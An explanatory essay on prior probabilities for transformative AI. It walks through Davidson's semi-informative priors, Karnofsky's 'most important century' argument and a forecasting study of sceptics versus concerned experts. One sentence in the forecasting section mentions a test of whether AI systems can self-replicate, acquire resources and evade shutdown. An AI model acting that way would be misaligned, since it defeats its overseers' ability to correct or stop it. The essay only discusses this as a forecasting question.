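# Outside-view priors on transformative AI: Davidson's semi-informative priors, Cotra's biological anchors and the demand for extraordinary evidence

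## The demand for extraordinary evidence and the starting probability behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Some researchers expect it within decades, and some of those expect it to end in catastrophe. Critics often reply that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that nobody has supplied any. How much evidence a claim needs depends on how probable it was beforehand, so this reply assumes a starting probability, or prior, which critics often leave unstated.

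Three works from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, bear on what that prior should be. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive, using the computation done by brains and by evolution as benchmarks. In 2021 Tom Davidson estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from little more than the length and size of the effort to build it. His report defines AGI as computer programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asked how good such forecasts have to be before anyone should take them seriously. He discloses in the essay that he was the organisation's co-chief executive at the time.

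### Who makes the charge

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, applies it to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill every human being. "This is an extraordinary claim. It requires extraordinary evidence," writes the reviewer, who finds only thought experiments and unexamined premises in the book. The reviewer objects in particular that the book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition, without evidence from actual systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with a similar complaint, that one would expect a book with this title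 to be full of evidence.

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, states the charge more exactly in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. The claim in question is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, reaches a thousand times its starting level before month 18, and approaches infinity at month 18. Thorstad doubts such claims because fast growth tends to stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one famous model of the period implied an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion. He therefore thinks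 it isn't enough to show that explosive growth is possible or that a few considerations favour it.

That is a decent argument for a low prior on that kind of growth. But Thorstad gives no number for the prior when he makes the charge, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Transformative AI could arrive without the kind of explosion he describes, in which case his low prior wouldn't apply to it.

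### The charge in odds

Bayes' rule says how evidence should move a probability, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of 1 in 100,000 is odds of 1 to 99,999, and a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Moving from that prior to 10% therefore requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99,999 ÷ 9, or about 11,000.

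| Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | about 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | about 111 |
| 8% | 1 to 11.5 | about 1.3 |

The 8% is Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036. A ratio of 1.3 is very weak evidence, while 11,000 is stronger evidence than most arguments about the future could provide. People can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from recent AI progress is and still reach very different probabilities. If everyone gives it a ratio of 20 to 1, the three priors in the table become roughly 0.02%, 2% and 63%.

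Everyday evidence can have a very large likelihood ratio. A published lottery result that matches one's ticket overcomes odds of millions to one, and people rightly believe it. The evidence about AI consists of arguments, trend lines and demonstrations, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much more probable these are if the claim is true than if it is false. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in the prior.

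A prior of this kind usually comes from the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases (the reference class) turned out and ignoring the details of the case at hand. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who announces that a startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and hardly any became anything like Google, so the founder starts from a tiny probability and has to explain what is different this time. That explanation uses the inside view, which means forecasting from the details. For AI, these are what the systems can do and how fast they improve. AI fits several reference classes (new technologies, failed prophecies of doom, ambitious research programmes, industrial revolutions), and these suggest very different starting probabilities.

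### Arrival and catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a project in April and May 2023 to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and eleven domain experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' median went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding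 doesn't explain the gap.

Different priors explain much of the disagreement. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived, as when many large mammals died out on most continents after humans came. They would be surprised if humanity survived for long alongside something smarter.

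Sceptics tended to list the steps that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities to get a small chance of extinction, while concerned participants listed the steps that must all go right and got a small chance of survival. Moving from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to 1. One of the best near-term tests the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On their own forecasts, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

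The groups hardly disagreed about whether AI would get that good. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The chance of catastrophe from such AI is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Dividing each group's median for catastrophe by its median for arrival is crude, but it puts the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives at about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Davidson and Cotra estimate only arrival, so a sceptic can accept every figure in both reports and still think the risk of catastrophe is far below 1%.

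Someone can agree that AGI is likely this century and still keep a low prior on its transforming the world soon after. The median sceptic gave only a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, against 43% for the median concerned participant. Some of the sceptics evidently expect very capable AI whose effects come slowly, because people take time to adopt it or because many uncommon tasks still need humans. With 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, the project can't show how common either way of reasoning is.

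### Counting centuries

Karnofsky defends claims about arrival in the stronger sense, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. He gives this more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thinks "that's too wild" is a reasonable first reaction, and says he had it himself. He asks which low prior might lie behind the reaction and whether that prior is justified.

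The prior that troubled Karnofsky most comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so the chance that it is any particular century is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasted billions of years, the chance would be below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky himself puts the probability for the present century at 15–30%, allowing for more than one meaning of "most important".

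Karnofsky answers that this century is visibly not a random draw. If the future is very long, people alive now are among the earliest humans. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and explored the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to expect that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for the launch. He admits that his own estimates are still about 100 times higher. Raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about 180 to 430.

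The improvement is also smaller than it looks, since 1 in 1,000 was already the top of the original range, and a sceptic needn't accept that a galaxy-wide civilisation is coming. Karnofsky's further observations may raise the prior more. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and growth at the current rate can't continue for more than another 80 centuries or so. If the most important century has to fall within this era of fast growth, there are only about 82 candidates, the prior rises to just over 1%, and the evidence needed falls to between about 14 to 1 and 35 to 1. Karnofsky doesn't make this calculation, and it depends entirely on that assumption, but it shows how much the choice of reference class can change the answer.

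William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, made the general argument more carefully in a 2019 forum post and then in the paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He calls a time influential to the extent that someone trying to improve the long-run future would rather spend resources directly then than at another time. His argument counts people instead of centuries, as Karnofsky's does. If we start by assuming that everyone who will ever live is equally likely to be among the most influential, and the future holds vastly more people than the past, the chance that we are among them is tiny. MacAskill didn't think the arguments for our special influence were strong enough to overcome that low starting probability. He also thought influence might well keep rising as people learn more, which would favour later generations.

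Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, replied in the comments on the 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the uniform prior, which was the wrong choice. Ord argued that when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, the prior should shrink with distance along it rather than stay even up to an arbitrary end point. The specifics of this case also favor a shrinking prior, because some of the events that would make a time uniquely influential, such as extinction or one set of values becoming permanently entrenched, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out all later ones.

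Suppose such an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening each century, and treat every value of that chance as equally likely at the outset. After *n* centuries without the event, the chance for the next century is 1/(*n* + 2). That is roughly 1 in 3,000 if we count from the first anatomically modern humans, about 3,000 centuries ago, and roughly 1 in 100 if we count from the start of civilisation. Neither estimate depends on the length of the future, so the 1 in 10 million figure no longer follows. But the choice of starting date changes the answer thirtyfold, and the formula gives the very first century a chance of one half, which is hard to believe. Ord's objection seems right to me as a reason to reject the tiniest priors, but less so as a way to choose a particular replacement.

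A commenter on Karnofsky's essay doubted that any of this bears on AI timelines, because "this century is the most important" and "transformative AI arrives this century" are different claims. Karnofsky rightly agreed that they differ. He gets his 15–30% for the first claim by multiplying about two-thirds for arrival, at least one-half that humans then stop being the main force in world events, and at least one-half that whatever replaces them can build a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. The century count supplies a prior for the first claim. It limits the prior for arrival only to the extent that arrival would make its century the most important one.

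If that link has a probability of one quarter, a 1 in 1,000 prior on the most important century caps the prior on arrival at 1 in 250. The commenter asked how many more revolutions as large as the industrial one might come before a galactic civilisation settled down. If there are ten, and each is equally likely to be the decisive one, the cap rises to 1%. With a hundred, it rises to 10%, and the count is no longer much of an argument against arrival. Another commenter answered that AI could speed up history enough to fit many of those revolutions into the same century, which would raise the link's probability again.

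### Steady growth and past hype

The objection from economic growth bears more directly on when transformative AI will arrive. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and the AI that Karnofsky describes might imply growth of 100% a year or more. If such growth were close, growth should already be speeding up, but in rich countries it has been stagnating. Karnofsky finds this objection reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

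His main answer is that two centuries is a short stretch of economic history. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and David Roodman's model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which extrapolates that long record, projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman advised reading those dates loosely, since the model can't fully accommodate an event as sudden as the industrial revolution. Economists also dispute whether the record shows continuous acceleration or a few eras with different growth rates.

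A critic in the essay's comments raised a harder objection, that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings had generally brought faster growth. Karnofsky accepted the point and said that economic trends alone would lead him to put the probability of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%. Moving from that probability to even odds takes evidence of between 9 and 19 to 1, which is substantial but far less than 11,000 to 1.

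The remaining objection is that excited technologists have always said AI was just around the corner. Karnofsky relies on a review of past forecasts by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who found one main period of inflated expectations about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial "expert systems". One bad period is too little evidence to show either that such forecasts always fail or that they can be trusted. In any case, a poor record mostly lowers the likelihood ratio that the forecasters' confidence deserves, and leaves open how probable the event was to start with.

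Karnofsky's more general complaint is that a habit of rejecting anything that sounds wild would reliably mislead the people who do live in the most important century. Any low prior misleads the people for whom the unlikely thing is true, and the usual remedy is to check the evidence, as a lottery player checks the ticket. He replies that overwhelming evidence won't always be available when people need it. This is a fair warning about the stakes, but not a reason to think the prior is higher.

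He turns to the record of AI research for that. He thinks a few decades of failure to build transformative AI is weak evidence against success in the next few, because the effort is young and the coming decades could contain a large share of all the work ever done on the problem. People sometimes tell him instead that the past failures leave no reason to expect the coming decades to differ.

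## Davidson's model: years of AI research as failed trials

Given a few assumptions, one can calculate how much that record of failure should count. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field. Each year since, this person has received a short bulletin listing the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation, and stating that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date. He concentrates on 2036 so that readers can compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of more than 10%.

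The isolated person knows some history, such as that science has often reached ambitious goals and that technologies which transform society are rare. They know nothing about what AI systems can do, not even that current systems fall short of AGI. Davidson wants a starting probability that people can then raise or lower using the evidence he leaves out. He makes one exception by letting the isolated person know that AI would become a serious, lasting field with AGI as a central aim, which nobody could have known in 1956. This presumably raises the probability of AGI a little, since some new fields die out.

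### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson starts from an old problem. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial whose chance of success, *p*, is fixed but unknown, with every value equally likely at the outset, as in the argument about centuries. For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and all of them have failed. A run of *n* failures has probability $(1-p)^n$, so Bayes' rule moves weight towards small values of *p*. The average value of *p*, which is also the chance that the next trial succeeds, becomes

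$$E(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

One can read this as the share of trials that succeeded, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

By the end of 2020, 64 years had failed, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

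$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks 20% is too high and has two objections to the method. First, before any trial has taken place, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Nobody should have believed that in 1956, because very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed straight away. Second, the answer depends on how long a trial lasts. With two-year trials the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

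The second problem barely affects the forecast. For 2021 to 2036, two-year trials give 19.5% and monthly trials give 20.0%, because the length of a trial hardly matters once many have failed. The absurd starting point is more serious. Under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but anyone who knows how research usually goes had good reason to doubt early success before the work began.

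### The four inputs

Davidson's remedy is to keep Laplace's method and make its hidden assumptions adjustable. There are four:

- The **first-trial probability** is the chance, judged before the effort began, that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of **virtual successes** sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses 1, the imaginary success above.
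- The **regime start-time** is the date from which failures count, usually 1956.
- The **trial definition** is a calendar year here, though Davidson also counts trials in research effort and in computation.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the number of virtual successes is *v*, and *n* trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Setting *N* = 2 and *v* = 1 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's preferred values are *N* = 300 and *v* = 1. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, and the chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%. Six more years have passed without AGI in Davidson's sense, and the same formula now gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for 2027 to 2036.

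With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. So a probability of 1/300, starting in 1956, gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years, which is not an optimistic assumption.

The choice of *v* matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years of research then fail. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate for the next year drops to 1/600. Davidson finds this far too low, since fifty failures shouldn't much surprise someone who expected a 1% chance each year. With 10 virtual successes, the estimate drops only to 1/105, and after a full century of failure it is still 1/110. That would make sense only for someone who already knew quite precisely how hard AGI was. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, which for *N* = 300 give a 3.6% and 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

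The problem of trial length also disappears if one chooses the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a fixed period, such as a 10% chance in the first twenty years. Monthly trials then get a lower first-trial probability than yearly ones, which offsets their greater number.

### Four reference classes

The estimate now depends almost entirely on *N*. Davidson set it by comparing AGI with four kinds of past or present undertaking, some chosen to suggest high probabilities and some to suggest low ones, as he explains in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of the work.

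Davidson most trusts the reference class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Such fields have a good record. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Sustained powered flight didn't exist in 1900, and people walked on the moon in 1969. The full report lists eleven successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, which Davidson tries to allow for. He thinks it would be hard to justify less than a 3% chance of AGI within a century of sustained effort, which puts the first-trial probability above 1/3000. His conservative estimate is 25% within a century, a first-trial probability of 1/300, and his optimistic one is 50% within fifty years, or about 1/50. In the summary he favours at least a 5% chance in the first fifty years, which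 means roughly 1/1000 or more.

Davidson checks this reasoning against the class of other exciting technologies that scientists are now attempting. If AGI deserves a decent probability because a serious field is pursuing it, so do the goals of other serious fields, and the expected number of successes mustn't be absurdly high. Davidson supposes that researchers are working on ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than half of one to arrive in a decade, which gives an upper bound of 1/100, or 1/300 if he expects fewer than a quarter of one. (A technology that started at 1/100 and has failed for 64 years has about a 6% chance in the next decade, so ten of them would produce slightly more than half of one.) He gives this class little weight because the count of ten and the expected arrivals are both guesses.

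Technologies that transformed work and society come closest to what the critics mean by calling AGI extraordinary. Davidson counts two, the Neolithic revolution and the industrial revolution. Two in 10,000 years is one in 5,000 a year, and a first-trial probability that low would give only a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036. But he assumes that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress, and progress is now much faster than it was for most of that period. On that assumption, the chance of some such development in 1957 was between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one possible development of this kind, so its chance can't be higher, and Davidson uses 1/130 as the upper bound in the full report. He gives this class only a little weight, because it has just two examples and arguably neither had as large an effect as AGI would.

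The assumption about progress seems reasonable to me, but the result depends heavily on it. A sceptic could also get a much lower number most easily from this class, because a ceiling of 1/130 is compatible with any smaller probability, including one in a million.

The fourth class is notable mathematical conjectures, which Davidson includes because AGI might need one deep insight. The research group AI Impacts studied how long such conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. That rate would imply a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson trusts it least because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

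He combines the four by judgement and arrives at a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The last column of the table below gives his results for one virtual success and a 1956 start. The other two columns follow from the same formula.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 100 years, judged in 1956 | Chance for 2021–2036 if past failures are ignored | Chance for 2021–2036 after 64 failures |
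|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.53% | 0.52% |

Even the bottom row is far above 1 in 100,000. Reaching 10% from there takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21, and from 1/1000 it takes about 7. However, the lower end of the range depends almost entirely on the first reference class, because two of the others give only upper bounds and Davidson barely trusts the conjectures. Someone who doesn't accept that serious fields tend to achieve their goals, or who thinks AGI is far more ambitious than anything on the list of successes, has little reason to treat 1/1000 as the lower limit.

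### Why past failure changes so little

The last two columns of the table hardly differ in the bottom rows because people who start with a low probability expect many years of failure. Someone who started at 1/1000 expected AGI to take roughly a thousand years and gave a 94% chance to 64 years without it, so those failures lower their yearly estimate only to 1/1064. Starting at Laplace's 1/2 gives the same run a chance of about 1.5%, and the estimate has to fall to 1/66.

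The failed trials therefore limit how high the estimate can be without making it very low. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, any first-trial probability up to Laplace's 1/2 gives at most a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But an estimate of 1% has to come from a belief, held before anyone tried, that AGI would be extremely hard. This is a good answer to people who say that decades of disappointment make AGI very unlikely soon, but not to someone who always thought AGI would take ten thousand years, because the failures give that person no reason to change their mind.

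A critic might reply that 1956 is far too late a start. People have tried to reduce their work for as long as there have been societies, and AGI would automate all of it, so perhaps the count of failures should begin in 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. But a year in the Bronze Age contained far less technological progress than a year in the 1960s, so it should count for much less. Davidson weights each year so that the years from 1956 to 2020 count as one trial each on average. When he weights by growth in French income per person, his proxy for progress at the technological frontier, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 add up to only 139 trials. Weighting by world population gives 168, and by world economic growth 220.

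With 139 extra failures, the estimate falls from 4.2% to 3.1% for a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 1.5% to 1.3% for 1/1000. French income per person probably understates ancient progress, which often went into feeding more people instead of making them richer, but the other two weightings give nearly the same answers. If the isolated person in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI can't be built at all, the effect is similarly modest, and the central estimate falls from 4.2% to 3.2%.

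### When AGI takes several steps

The model treats AI research as a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. This is plainly false, because research builds on earlier research. Taken literally, the model implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, but 1970 was surely more likely. Davidson discusses the problem at greater length in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

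One answer is to start counting later, say in 1966, once researchers had had time to lay some groundwork. Davidson admits that this isn't fully satisfactory, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped in a particular year. His better answer is to use models in which AGI needs several things. In the simplest, AGI has a number of independent components, each with its own first-trial probability and run of trials, and arrives when all of them are done. He sets the inputs so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at about 25%, as in the main case. That means a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a single component, 1/100 each for two, and about 1/17 each for ten.

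The chance of AGI then starts near zero, climbs, and overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years. The chance by 2036 is a little higher with more components, going from 4.2% with one to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Davidson also simulated a model in which the steps must come one after another. Its chances are even lower in the early years and higher in the later ones, and after about fifty years its yearly chance is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

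The results agree because the isolated person doesn't know how many steps remain, and after several decades there might be only one. They also agree because Davidson holds the hundred-year chance fixed, which a critic need not accept. If AGI has a hundred independent parts and is unlikely even within five hundred years, the chance by 2036 can be tiny. Davidson thinks his reference classes make it unreasonable to be confident of this, but he gives it some weight.

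We get a tiny probability more directly if we know that several independent steps were still unsolved in 2020, after 64 years of work on each. Even Laplace's generous rule gives each step only a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance of solving all of them is 4% with two steps, 0.8% with three and 0.03% with five. If we instead use the 1/100 that Davidson uses for each part of a two-part AGI, the chance is already 0.8% with two unsolved steps.

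This seems to me the best case the framework allows for a very low estimate, but it needs two strong assumptions. The first is that the steps are independent, so that solving one gives no information about how hard the others are. If researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 steps, the calculation would still give 0.8% for the last three, which is hard to believe. In practice, one advance in training often improves many abilities at once. The second assumption is that the critic knows which steps are left, which the person in isolation doesn't. A sceptic who has such a list is making an inside-view argument rather than relying on a low prior, and needs evidence that the listed steps are necessary, unsolved and unrelated. Even then, the estimate doesn't stay low, because with three unsolved steps Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance of AGI by 2120.

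Davidson argues that his results depend on his choice of inputs, not on the mathematical form. For example, if the yearly chance stayed at 1/300 however many years passed without success, the estimate for 2036 would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. He expects the results of other reasonable models to differ by no more than a factor of two, but concedes that he tried only a few.

The economist Robin Hanson, who also reviewed the report, was less comfortable with this. If the true distribution of arrival dates is a lump somewhere in the future, a model in which probability falls steadily from the start will be most wrong about the earliest dates. Such a simple model might get the median roughly right and still be badly wrong about the chance of early arrival, which is what Davidson wants to estimate. The multi-step models partly address Hanson's concern because they lower the probability of arrival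 in the first decades. They can't rule out a lump that begins well after 2036, which nobody can do without looking at how AI research is going.

### Whether AGI has a reference class at all

Another objection is that AGI has no suitable reference class. Nothing like it has happened before, so any number taken from past cases depends on which cases the forecaster picked. Davidson accepts much of this. He says in the summary that there are no clear historical analogies to AGI and that other people would have reached different probabilities. In the full report he explains that he used these four classes because they gave usable constraints, and that they may not be the most relevant.

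Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems, the time between first conceiving of a technology and building it (from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing for computers), and very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. Davidson didn't work out what these would imply. The ancient ambitions might well lower the estimate, though one of them, flying to the moon, has been achieved. He does explain why AGI should be considered more likely than the philosopher's stone: a serious field is working on it, most relevant experts think it feasible, and humans show that general intelligence is physically possible.

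Davidson defends using several weak reference classes on the grounds that together they may narrow the range even if none deserves much trust alone. That works if their errors are unrelated, but Davidson chose and interpreted all four classes and set their weights, so a bias in his judgement could affect all of them. Hájek and Strasser objected to the precision of the final figure, which was 7.3% in the draft they read. They thought that, given the vague inputs and arbitrary choices, he should have given a wider range, or perhaps no exact probability at all.

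I think these criticisms are right about the 4.2%, which nobody should treat as accurate to within a factor of two or three. But they don't support a tiny prior. Someone who says AGI would be too extraordinary to expect is also using a reference class, that of big changes that mostly didn't happen. A critic who thinks no reference class fits AGI has to reject that one too, and so can't consistently call the prior very low as well as unknown.

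Testing the method against history would be more informative than arguing about which reference classes fit. Davidson suggests listing the developments that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and checking whether his approach would have assigned those developments sensible probabilities. He left this test for future research.

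## Davidson's results once research effort and computing power are counted

The 4.2% estimate gives every year of AI research since 1956 the same weight, although far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far more powerful computers. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other definitions of a trial. The first is a 1% rise in total researcher-years, which is all the time researchers have ever spent on AI. The second is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. Both inputs have been growing fast, so the years up to 2036 contain unusually many trials.

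Davidson counts percentage rises in effort because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI will take. He explains that if every extra researcher-year had the same chance of success, almost all the probability of AGI would fall within one or two orders of magnitude of effort. With effort growing exponentially, most of that probability would fall within about twenty years, and the person in isolation has no grounds for such a precise forecast.

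### Research effort

An economic model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, supports the same choice. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *L* the number of AI researchers. Technology then improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \delta L A^{\phi}$$

where δ is a constant and φ measures how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a fairly steady percentage rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. Adding up the progress over time makes *A* proportional to $R^{1/(1-\phi)}$, where *R* is total researcher-years. If φ is 0.5, for example, every 1% rise in total research improves the technology by about 2%, however much research came before. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology is equally likely to produce AGI. This is a judgement, based on his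 impression that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each successive 1%.

He sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at an ordinary rate gets the same results as before. His ordinary rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown at about that rate for twenty years. At 11%, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 typical years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

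$$\frac{40}{299 + 159 + 40} \approx 8.0\%$$

Growth has less effect than one might expect because it adds to past failures as well as future trials. Even at 21% a year the estimate is only 11%, and no constant growth rate since 1956 could raise it above 20%, the figure from Laplace's rule. The growth data are poor. Davidson's sources imply anything from 3% to 21% a year, and they mostly count papers or conference attendance instead of researchers. If he takes 8.6% as the ordinary rate, which is at the high end for individual fields, the estimate falls to 5.1%.

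### Computing power

To use computation as the trial, Davidson needs to convert computing power into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation, so a tenfold rise in the largest training run counts as about 11 typical years.

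Davidson starts counting from the amount of computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 computation was about 100 billion times cheaper, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these amount to nearly eighteen tenfold increases in computation, which he counts as 193 typical years of failure to develop AGI. By 2036 he expects computation to be another 100 times cheaper and the largest run to cost between $100 million and $100 billion. This adds 37 to 69 typical years and gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 7% to 12%.

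The middle of that range is about 10%. The further increase to 15% comes mostly from averaging rather than from growth. Davidson averages this version with three others that borrow estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution, which give about 12%, 17% and 22%. The two highest count only failures after a training run first used as much computation as a human brain does in about two weeks. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times that amount, so there were few failures to count. Davidson concedes that borrowing these estimates departs somewhat from the spirit of the report, because the person in isolation isn't supposed to know how much computation AGI might need.

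| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% rise in largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Fast growth in computation can also raise the estimate from a sceptical starting point. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 per year gives a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036 if each calendar year counts as a trial. If computation is counted and the largest training run costs $100 billion by then, the same starting point gives 2% at Davidson's exchange rate between computation and research, and 8% if a doubling of computation is worth as much as a doubling of research. But a sceptic about AGI may well doubt that anyone would spend $100 billion, and Davidson thinks such spending plausible only if earlier systems have been lucrative.

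### The final estimates

Davidson's central estimate combines these versions. It starts with a weight of 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights according to the probability each version gave to AGI not being built by 2020. With his inputs, the final weights are about 33% on calendar years, 26% on research, 28% on computation and 13% on impossibility.

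Davidson uses the example of a button to show that keeping the weights fixed would be inconsistent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, and otherwise each press has a 50% chance of making one. Someone who never adjusts these weights gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, so they give three silent presses in a row a 42% chance. That is too low, because there is already a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound.

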